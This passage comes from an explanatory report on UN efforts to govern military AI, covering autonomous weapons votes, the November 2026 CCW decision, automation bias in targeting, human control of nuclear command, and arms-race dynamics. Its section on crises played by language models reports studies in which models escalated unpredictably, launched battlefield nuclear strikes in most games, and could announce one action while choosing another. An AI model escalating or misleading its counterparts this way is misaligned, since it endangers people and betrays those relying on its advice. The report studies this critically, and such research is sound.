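| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The full Assembly adopted the first of these resolutions in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In it, states stressed the urgent need to address the dangers of these weapons and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The second passed on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. It set up informal talks in New York the following year (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). Officials from 96 countries attended them on 12 and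 13 May 2025 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The talks could cover subjects that get little time in Geneva, such as human rights, the spread of weapons and regional stability.

The 2026 draft, on which China abstained, went further. Løvold reported that states used it to urge the parties to the CCW to start negotiating an instrument on these weapons.

The word "instrument" covers a voluntary code as well as a treaty, which made it easier to vote yes, so the 163 votes in favour did not all amount to demands for a ban. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement during the November conference, about half of the UN's members. The count includes states merely open to negotiating one. The CCW, however, was free to ignore the resolution.

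### The decision of November 2026

CCW states hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what the expert group should do next. The states had three proposals to consider, including a compromise from the Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who chaired the committee responsible.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
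| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and states never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Magnus Løvold, who openly favours a treaty, described the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week, but by Thursday evening delegates had bracketed all its main terms to mark disagreement. On Friday the chair tried a "framework protocol", which few people in the room seemed to understand, and then a text with both binding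 and non-binding parts.

At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". The proposal no longer included a commitment to a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

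Under the final document, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports it, the expert group must produce an instrument by consensus, again without prejudging its nature. The group must work out how existing law applies to these weapons, what measures would help states follow it, and whether it needs codifying and developing. In its 2028 report, the group must then recommend a legal form, including whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The first session starts on 1 March 2027.

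The group now has to write the agreement itself, whereas the previous mandate only required it to list elements, and it has two years instead of three. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are fair, but the ICRC's concern is more important because the main obstacle remains, which is that any party can block the report in 2028 or the recommendation to make the text binding.

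### Where the military powers stand

Russia has voted against all of the Assembly's resolutions. It regards the CCW as the right forum and says human control is important, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also sees military and humanitarian advantages in autonomous weapons. In September it said the expert group should remain a forum for discussion, and it acted consistently with that in November.

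The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and, after a change of president, against those of 2025 and 2026. In its November working paper, it said it preferred a non-binding document because states can revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. The United States has offered more detailed proposals than Russia, including specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges on how armed forces apply the law. Those exchanges would also be useful under a treaty, but a state that fears its rival's drones can rely very little on a voluntary text.

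China's position is the least clear. In September it supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but it did not say whether it wanted a treaty. Because it defines unacceptable weapons narrowly, it could support a ban without giving up much. In October it abstained, which kept it out of the small group voting no without committing it to anything.

France and the United Kingdom are closer to the majority, and neither insisted on a treaty in September. France favours the two-part approach and said that the next mandate could be to negotiate, though it would accept whatever had consensus. The United Kingdom spoke of preserving the consensus and building on the report, and did not ask for negotiations.

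Among the other states with advanced drones, India voted against the 2023 resolution. In September 2026 it asked for more time to deliberate, warned against stigmatising new technology and said that countries "inhabit different security realities". *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that Israel voted no in 2025 and 2026 and opposed a binding treaty in November. Ukraine has not set out an official policy.

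Russia and the United States could also veto any attempt to impose general rules through the Security Council. Supporters of a treaty therefore have to persuade them, wait, or go ahead without them.

### A treaty without the main producers

States have bypassed the CCW before. In 1996 its parties agreed only on limited new rules for landmines, and Canada then led a separate process that produced the mine ban treaty within about a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most other countries did, and production and trade fell sharply. Løvold argues that states serious about AI weapons should now look outside the CCW too. Panama has suggested the less drastic step of exploring the CCW's Article 8, which covers amendments and new protocols.

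Singapore, which also hopes for binding rules, gave the best reason for caution in September, when it told the preparatory meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons stayed out. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them to another forum, because competing forums could deepen the divisions. The Philippines, by contrast, said that great powers should not dominate a matter that concerns every country.

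How much the absent producers matter depends on which danger a treaty is meant to reduce. A treaty without Russia would not remove any autonomous drones from the war in Ukraine, and Russia's neighbours would probably refuse to sign. It could still stop its members from using such drones against people, require them to control exports, and make companies in those countries more hesitant to sell the parts. Mines are an encouraging but limited precedent. A government that wants to stop mines from spreading can control factories that make little else, but the computer in an autonomous drone is also an ordinary product used in robots and cameras.

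## Human control over targeting and nuclear launch

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover software that proposes a target and leaves the order to an officer. Many states worry about such software too, because an officer who has only seconds to check a recommendation, or who has learned to trust the machine, may approve it without really deciding. The same worry applies to nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised that a human will decide whether to use them, but they have said much less about the software that informs the decision.

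### What decision-support systems do

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to the person making the decision. The bomb used in a resulting strike may contain no AI. One kind of system combines drone video, intercepted calls and records of earlier strikes to produce a list of buildings or people with a score for each. Another suggests which aircraft or gun should attack a target.

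An autonomous weapon and a decision-support system can use the same software to recognise a truck. With decision support, a person must then, at least formally, consider that particular target and approve or reject it, whereas nobody does so once an autonomous weapon has been activated.

These systems could also protect civilians. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), which summarises governments' views, mentions a better picture of where civilians are, fewer human errors and easier investigation of civilian deaths. People also make grave mistakes without bad advice from a computer. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing. A fair test of decision support is therefore whether officers make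 better decisions with the software than without it.

### Automation bias

To check a software recommendation properly, an officer needs enough time, some evidence from outside the software, and the freedom to reject the recommendation. Armies usually buy the software to work faster, which reduces the time for checking, and more recommendations reduce it further. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, can also make the officer less likely to use the time that remains.

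Psychologists first studied this bias mainly in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with a very reliable computer that warned of problems and recommended responses. When the computer failed to flag a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. Students followed the computer's wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though the instruments in front of them were correct.

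*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested a judgement closer to targeting. More than 500 people in two experiments played drone operators. They saw a rapid series of images with symbols that marked friend or enemy, then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and about two-thirds of the time in the larger experiment. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

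The participants were not soldiers, their decisions killed no one, and they saw each image so briefly that they had good reason to doubt themselves. Targeting staff have training and more information, but they may face exhaustion and pressure from superiors, which neither experiment reproduced.

Training may help, but a small amount may not. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make military officers trust it more without making them better at finding mistakes.

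In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence crew shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border, killing both airmen, after the system classified it as an incoming missile. A Pentagon advisory board later found that Patriot crews had been trained to trust the software.

### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

The most detailed account from a recent war is the journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in *+972 Magazine* on Israel's campaign in Gaza. Citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, he reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90% of them correct. According to the officers, the army then let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data. They said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike,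 mainly to check that the target was a man.

The Israeli army disputes this. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and says it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It says analysts must examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful. Nobody has published records of how long the reviews took or how many recommendations officers rejected, which could settle the matter. But the army has confirmed that software greatly increased the pace of producing targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that a targeting system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, compared with about 50 a year in the past.

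The United States uses Maven, a system that finds possible targets in images and other data. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces used it to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. The American military says that people stay in charge. After strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets and that a person checked its output at every step.

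Human control also depends on how many decisions each person has to check. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an American army corps using Maven had about 20 people doing targeting work that had taken about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps hoped to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to attack. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be plenty of time to assess a tank in an empty desert, where the image shows nearly everything an officer needs to know, but it is very little time to decide whether a man in an apartment block belongs to an armed group.

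### A hundred recommendations

The disputed figures from Gaza make a useful example even if they are wrong. Suppose software recommends attacks on 100 people, 10 of them civilians, and an officer spends 20 seconds on each recommendation, or about 33 minutes in total. Suppose also that the officer catches 30% of the errors and never rejects a correct recommendation. The 30% is an assumption, since nobody has published a measured rate for real targeting. The officer then removes three civilians from the list and approves attacks on the other seven.

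| Errors caught | Attacks approved | Civilians wrongly targeted | Share of approved attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 30% | 97 | 7 | 7.2% |
| 80% | 92 | 2 | 2.2% |

A person approved every attack in all three cases, so a rule that requires only human approval does not distinguish between them. The table also leaves out family members and neighbours killed in attacks on correctly identified targets.

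If each careful check took 20 minutes, one officer would need 33 hours, and the army would lose much of the speed it wanted from the software. Sixty officers could finish in the original 33 minutes, so human control depends partly on how many trained people an army is willing to pay for.

Experience won't necessarily correct a careless reviewer, because an officer who approves everything is right 90% of the time and may never learn about the errors unless somebody investigates the strikes. Airport security managers insert false images of weapons among the X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. Armies could similarly plant known errors among the recommendations during exercises to measure what share officers catch. A government that promises human control could be asked for that figure.

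### Four parts of nuclear command

Nuclear command involves several jobs, and a promise that "a human decides" usually concerns only one of them.

| Part | What AI might do | Does "a human decides" rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Judge whether satellite and radar signals show an attack | No |
| Advice | Summarise the situation, rank options and predict the enemy's response | No |
| Launch decision | Order the use of nuclear weapons | Yes |
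| Transmission of orders | Route messages around damaged links and check that they are genuine | No, if software only passes on a person's order |

Early warning is probably where bad AI could do the most harm without breaking the promise of human control over nuclear launch. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. If software had shown him a single figure, such as a 98% chance of attack, he might not have seen the reasons for doubt. If a leader had then ordered retaliation, a human would still have made the launch decision.

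Good software might instead have dismissed the alarm sooner because ground radars had detected nothing. AI could improve early warning by comparing more sources than a tired officer can. But developers have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train or test it on, so its confidence estimates would be based largely on simulations.

Advice from software can narrow a decision in a less obvious way, because a leader who sees three options on a screen may not ask what a fourth would be, or why the software ranked retaliation first. Simulated crises in which language models make the decisions reveal little about this, because they do not test how a leader treats a model's advice. Faulty software could also delay a president's order to cancel an attack, so that the missiles launch despite the president's decision.

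It can be unclear whether a human made the decision to launch. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to published accounts, once leaders had activated it, sensors looked for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command, and a small crew in a bunker could then launch. If such a system had no crew, a government could still claim that a human had decided, because someone had switched it on. A promise of human control would exclude that system only if it specified that a person decides after the reported attack, knowing what has happened.

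Leaders would have little time to decide on a nuclear launch with or without AI. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and after detection and checks a president might have ten minutes or less to respond before it lands. This time pressure comes mainly from plans to launch before the enemy's warheads arrive. A country that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can wait to respond, so changing those plans might protect human judgement more than any rule on software.

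### The General Assembly's texts on military AI

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI, in December 2024. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* explains that states affirmed that international law applies and asked the Secretary-General for a report on uses other than autonomous weapons. He published the report in June 2025.

In their replies, governments disagreed about human control. Many stressed it, and some used the phrase "meaningful human control". Others objected that the phrase was not defined well enough and could hamper legitimate research. Some preferred a binding framework, while others saw no need for new law at present. In his conclusions, the UN Secretary-General repeated his call for human control of nuclear weapons and recommended that the Assembly set up a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

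States agreed to much less than he wanted. Resolution 80/58 of December 2025 arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The General Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States voted against it, having supported a similar text a year earlier. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States warned of centralised control of AI, as it had in the Security Council. That warning was out of proportion to a three-day meeting that had no power to make decisions.

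The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Klare reports that Russia firmly opposed any binding measure and that participants broadly agreed only that more talks would be useful.

### The vote on AI in nuclear command

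Mexico proposed a separate resolution on nuclear command in 2025, after consultations that began in July. The UN General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

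The text uses the word "demands", but the Assembly can only recommend. It applies to the whole command system, not just the launch order, but does not define control or oversight. Software that advises a leader to launch would seem to comply as long as the leader can refuse.

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the draft in the First Committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The table compares that vote with the Assembly's vote on the general text.

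| Nuclear-armed states | General text on military AI | Text on nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea | Against | Against |
| France, United Kingdom | In favour or absent | Against |
| China, India, Pakistan | In favour or absent | Not against |

RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that all nuclear weapon states abstained or voted against the resolution, so China probably abstained. The votes of India and Pakistan are less certain, because "nuclear weapon states" often means only the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

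France and the United Kingdom can hardly object to human control itself, because the resolution quotes their own policy of keeping it for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". That policy also covers early warning and the transmission of orders, whereas the 2024 statement by the United States and China covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. France explained several of its votes on nuclear texts jointly with Britain and the United States.

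The American delegate added that disarmament did not suffer from "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate blamed China and Russia for failing to engage in serious arms control. This complaint explains impatience with UN texts in general better than a vote against this one, which created no working group and, as Mexico told the committee, cost nothing. The nuclear powers may have objected more to the text's link between human control and disarmament, and to its request that they describe how they command their weapons. Israel has the added difficulty that it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. Russia's opposition fits its general resistance to new rules on military AI outside the Geneva talks.

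Some states that broadly shared Mexico's aim criticised the text. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text mixed up ordinary digital faults with risks particular to AI, and could have included more on how AI might reduce the danger of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt complained that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear powers, who "still elected to turn their back".

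At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

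## What an AI arms race is and whether one is under way

Armed forces that use software to speed up targeting or early warning often say that a rival could otherwise act first. Most talk of an AI arms race also centres on the fear of falling behind, although people use the phrase for several kinds of competition, some of which have little to do with weapons.

### Four kinds of competition

In an arms race, rivals build up their military capability in response to one another. In a 1958 essay that scholars still cite, the American political scientist Samuel Huntington limited the term to peacetime build-ups that come from conflicting aims or mutual fear. In an AI arms race, the capability is military AI, such as drones that find their own targets or software that plans attacks.

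One way to tell an arms race from ordinary modernisation is to ask whether a country would have bought less if its rival had bought less. An air force that replaces worn-out jets with drones is modernising, but tripling the order because a neighbour has demonstrated a drone swarm would be part of a race.

| Kind of competition | Who competes | For what | What would slow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Rival armed forces | Military advantage | Restraint that each side can check |
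| Commercial competition | Companies | Customers and profit | Regulation or weak demand |
| Race for general AI | Companies, and governments that back them | The most capable system for intellectual work of every kind | A rule that covers all the leading developers |
| Ordinary modernisation | Nobody in particular | Replacing old equipment | A smaller budget |

Commercial and military competition in AI overlap in practice. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies had developed their models mainly for ordinary customers, but a model that summarises company reports can also summarise intelligence reports. A foreign government may therefore see a new commercial model as a military advance, even if the company was only trying to win customers from a competitor.

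### What states mean by the phrase in the Council

At the September 2025 open debate, most of the speakers who mentioned an arms race meant a race in weapons. Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, asked all countries, "major countries in particular", to be prudent with military AI to prevent an arms race, according to the United Nations transcript. Algeria's foreign minister wanted clear rules for military and security uses of AI to curb a "new arms race, which knows no controls". President Lee of South Korea warned that an AI-driven arms race could make the world less stable. But he also said that AI was becoming a key measure of national power, and that countries had to compete and cooperate at the same time.

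Russia's representative, Polyanskiy, was talking about the race for general AI when he warned of existential risks from trying to outpace geopolitical rivals in a poorly understood technology. He mentioned the arms race only as a comparison, so his speech is weak evidence that Russia believes armies are racing to acquire AI weapons.

Kratsios, speaking for the United States, did not use the phrase. He wanted his country to lead in the most advanced models, to make American AI "a global gold standard" that allies would buy, and to help soldiers decide faster. These aims arguably cover three of the four kinds of competition. The News International reported that by September 2026 the United States was describing itself to the Council as the leader in "frontier superintelligence", a claim about general AI.

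Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, gave the most concrete example. He said that in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous loitering munitions against another for the first time. He spoke for one side of that conflict and did not explain how the munitions chose their targets. But he described well why such weapons worry neighbours, saying that they make force easier to use and leave less time for diplomacy.

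The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, told the same debate that "malign actors are racing ahead" with AI and that countries like his must invest in defensive uses of it. He added that this was "not a call for a new arms race". He may well have meant it, but a rival government could make the same argument about Greece and its allies.

### The security dilemma as a game

In what political scientists call the security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, its rival cannot be sure that the weapons are only for defence and arms too, and both end up less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of military AI are hard to tell apart, because software that guides an interceptor towards a drone may need few changes to guide a drone towards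 a truck.

A simple game shows why two states might arm even if both would prefer not to. Powers A and B each choose to restrain themselves or build AI weapons. The first number in each cell is the value of the result to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what these outcomes are worth to a real government.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
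| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. So A does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both build and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Better relations alone will not fix this, because A would gain by building even if it were certain that B would hold back.

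Now suppose that building alone is worth only 2. This could happen if a power thought that weapons it had rushed into service had an even chance of failing so badly that it gained nothing, since half of 4 is 2. A's best choice then depends on what it expects B to do. If *p* is the probability that B shows restraint, A can expect 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from building. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above 50%. Trust matters a great deal here, and a hotline or a believable public promise could change the result.

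Governments can also make secret building less attractive by making it easier to detect. Suppose the two powers have agreed to restrain themselves in the earlier case, where building alone is worth 4. If A cheats, B will discover it with probability *d* and respond by building too, which leaves A with 1. If B does not find out, A gets 4. Cheating is therefore worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so A does better by keeping it when *d* is greater than one third.

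The one-third threshold holds only if B discovers cheating at once and never raises a false alarm. If B discovers the cheating only halfway through the period, A gets the average of 4 and 1, which is 2.5, and *d* has to exceed two thirds. False alarms also raise the threshold. If there is a one-in-four chance that B wrongly accuses an honest A and both then build, keeping the agreement is worth only 2.5, and *d* has to exceed one half.

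Some AI activity would probably pass these tests. A data centre for training the largest models can use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph it. A software update to a drone leaves no such trace. An agreement on very large training runs would therefore be easier to check than one on the software inside weapons, which is why Bengio's call for verification research matters.

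Detection does much less to end a race that has already begun. If B is openly building, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by continuing, however good its satellites are. To end the race, the two powers would have to stop together.

### Budgets, deployments and doctrine

Showing that a race is under way requires evidence that rivals are building up unusually fast and are doing so because of each other. The evidence is most detailed for the United States because its budget is largely public.

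| | Money | In use or on show | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $13.4 billion requested for autonomy in 2026, and about $54 billion for one office in 2027 | Maven in the 2026 strikes on Iran; hundreds of drones from the Replicator programme | An "AI-first" force |
| China | No published figure for AI; official defence budget up 7% in 2026 | Uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines in the September 2025 parade | "Intelligentised" armed forces |
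| Russia | No published figure for AI; planned defence budget slightly lower in 2026 than in 2025 | Drones with machine vision in Ukraine, some apparently meant to choose targets | A separate branch for uncrewed systems, since November 2025 |

The Pentagon's 2026 budget request was the first to list autonomy separately, at $13.4 billion, or about 1.4% of the department's whole request. Of that, $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft, including ones that people fly remotely, so the AI share was smaller still. The 2027 request included about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that had received roughly $225 million the year before. This was still less than 4% of a $1.5 trillion defence request, and the money had been requested, not spent. But it is hard to describe such an increase as routine replacement of old equipment.

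China's official defence budget has grown by about 7% a year for several years, which looks more like steady modernisation than a sudden response to a rival. But AI's share of that budget could be growing rapidly. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used procurement records to estimate that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. In 2025 the centre counted more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards from the previous two years. Public notices leave out secret work, and the number of contracts does not show how much they cost or whether the equipment works.

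The United States and China have both said they are responding to others. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and said it was meant to overcome China's advantage in numbers. It had delivered hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. China's 2019 defence white paper warned of a growing technological gap with the leading militaries and said war was evolving towards "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is part of nearly everything an army does. Neither statement proves why a government bought a particular weapon, since armed forces often cite a threatening rival when they ask for money.

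The Pentagon has also become more willing in its doctrine to accept risk for the sake of speed. In its AI strategy of January 2026, it told the armed forces that moving too slowly was a greater danger than imperfect alignment. A rival that reads this has a reason to hurry too and to test its own systems less.

Russia is not among the leading developers of general AI, and the Zaporizhzhia drone ran on an American computer. But Russia and Ukraine are in the clearest cycle of action and reaction anywhere. Each side's jamming has pushed the other towards drones that need no radio link, and each studies the other's wreckage for ideas. Huntington would not have called this an arms race, because the two countries are at war and would be adapting their weapons anyway. In other respects it fits the definition better than the rivalry between the United States and China does.

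### The case against the term

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, argued in his 2021 article *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that countries were competing over military AI but were not in an arms race. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon had spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, around 0.7% of its budget. In major arms races of the past, such as the British-German battleship race before 1914, each navy spent a large part of its budget on the contest. Scharre still thought the competition dangerous, because armies that feared falling behind might use AI before they had tested it properly.

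Another objection is that AI is not a weapon. The political theorist Heather Roff wrote in 2019 that it is closer to a general set of techniques, with uses from logistics to medicine, so nobody can count it as states once counted missiles. A government that says it is "ahead in AI" could mean that its companies release better chatbots, which is weak evidence of whether its army could win a war.

American trade policy also fits poorly with an all-out arms race. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow China's military modernisation. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The United States would be unlikely to allow these sales if it saw its contest with China as mainly military.

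Scharre's figures are now out of date, and the 2027 budget request weakens his argument as it applies to drones. Roff's objection still holds. On present evidence, it is reasonable to say that the United States and China are in the early stages of an arms race in autonomous weapons, although China's part is much harder to measure. The evidence does not support the broader claim that all of AI is an arms race, because most of the money in the field comes from companies that expect to sell products and services and would keep competing if every army stopped buying.

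### Crises played by language models

Some researchers have had language models play governments to explore what AI would do in a confrontation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues created eight fictional countries, all run by the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, from opening talks to launching a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. They tested five models in three situations, one of which began without any conflict.

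All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their forces in response to each other, even when the game had started peacefully. A few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The worst behaviour came from a version of GPT-4 without the training companies use to make models safer and more helpful, and no sensible government would use that version as an adviser.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) and was not reassured. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states against each other. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and sometimes an accident made an action more severe than the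 one the model had chosen.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon. No model surrendered or made concessions, though some reduced their level of violence. All-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games but far more aggressive in games with a known final turn.

The 95% figure is almost no guide to how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons, which none has done since 1945. The models faced no voters, generals or families, and nobody died if they chose badly. They may also have learned from novels and films in which a nuclear crisis has to reach a climax. Payne ran only 21 games among three models, and the exact rate could have been very different with different instructions. To test this objection, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter made simple changes to the instructions and settings in Rivera's game in 2025, and escalation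 fell substantially.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with human experts, which the other studies had not done. In the study, 214 national security experts worked in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated teams in the same crisis. The models and the experts made many of the same choices, but the models could be more aggressive. When the researchers told the models that all the players were pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, the models' decisions hardly changed. A model that responds so little to such a difference is a poor tool for predicting how a particular foreign leader will behave.

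These experiments are most useful as product tests. An army that wants a model's advice in a crisis could run it through hundreds of such games, vary the deadline or the wording, and see whether the advice changes from caution to attack. The experiments cannot show whether an arms race is under way, because the rivals in them are simulated.

### Whether anyone can slow down

Bengio told the Council in September 2026 that the race between AI companies is "the product of choices" and "not a law of nature", as Stanciuc reported. He said the companies claimed they would slow down if they could, and he answered that they can. He was talking about the race for general AI, and his argument does not apply directly to armies.

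The companies reply that if one of them stopped, another would simply take the lead. Amodei made a version of this argument at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, saying that foreign rivals were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to reach. In the game's terms, he was saying that a company that restrains itself while others build gets 0.

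There is some evidence for this. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon moved to cut the company off, and OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work almost at once. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits, so it may not have won the work by being less careful. But Anthropic's refusal did not make the Pentagon use less AI.

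Still, the reply shows only that a single company cannot stop the race. It leaves open whether the companies could slow down together, or whether governments could make them. Amodei said at the same forum that, if China could not get advanced chips, the main competition would be between his company and Google DeepMind, and that he was confident he could work that out with its head, Demis Hassabis. In saying this, he conceded a good part of Bengio's point. There are only a handful of leading developers, far fewer than the states that can build drones, and their largest data centres are hard to hide. Competition law might stop them from agreeing on a slowdown privately, which is another reason governments would have to be involved.

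Bengio is therefore right that people could change the conditions of the race, and the companies are right that one firm's restraint would achieve little. The companies could help by saying publicly which rule they would accept if it also bound their competitors. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that preventing disaster could not be left to the companies, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). But the United States, which has the most power over them, does not want to impose a slowdown.

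The Center on International Cooperation described the American and Chinese positions at that meeting as opposite. They were opposite on who should write the rules but closer on how fast to develop AI, since neither government is reported to have offered to slow its own companies down.

### China's charge of "digital hegemony"

Fu Cong, China's ambassador, blamed the rivalry on countries that form exclusive technology blocs and force others to choose sides. According to 界面新闻's *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026), he said this helps certain major powers monopolise technology and seek "digital hegemony". He said it would also split technical standards, make systems incompatible and hurt smaller countries most. He named no country, but the United States was the obvious target. A year earlier Ma had criticised "high fences around a small yard", a play on the phrase American officials used for their chip restrictions.

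The charge of "digital hegemony" is mostly about trade and influence. Fu made his appeal to avoid an arms race and strategic miscalculation in a separate passage on military AI. Xinhua's longer report of the speech left out the phrase "digital hegemony", so China may not have wanted to make it the main message.

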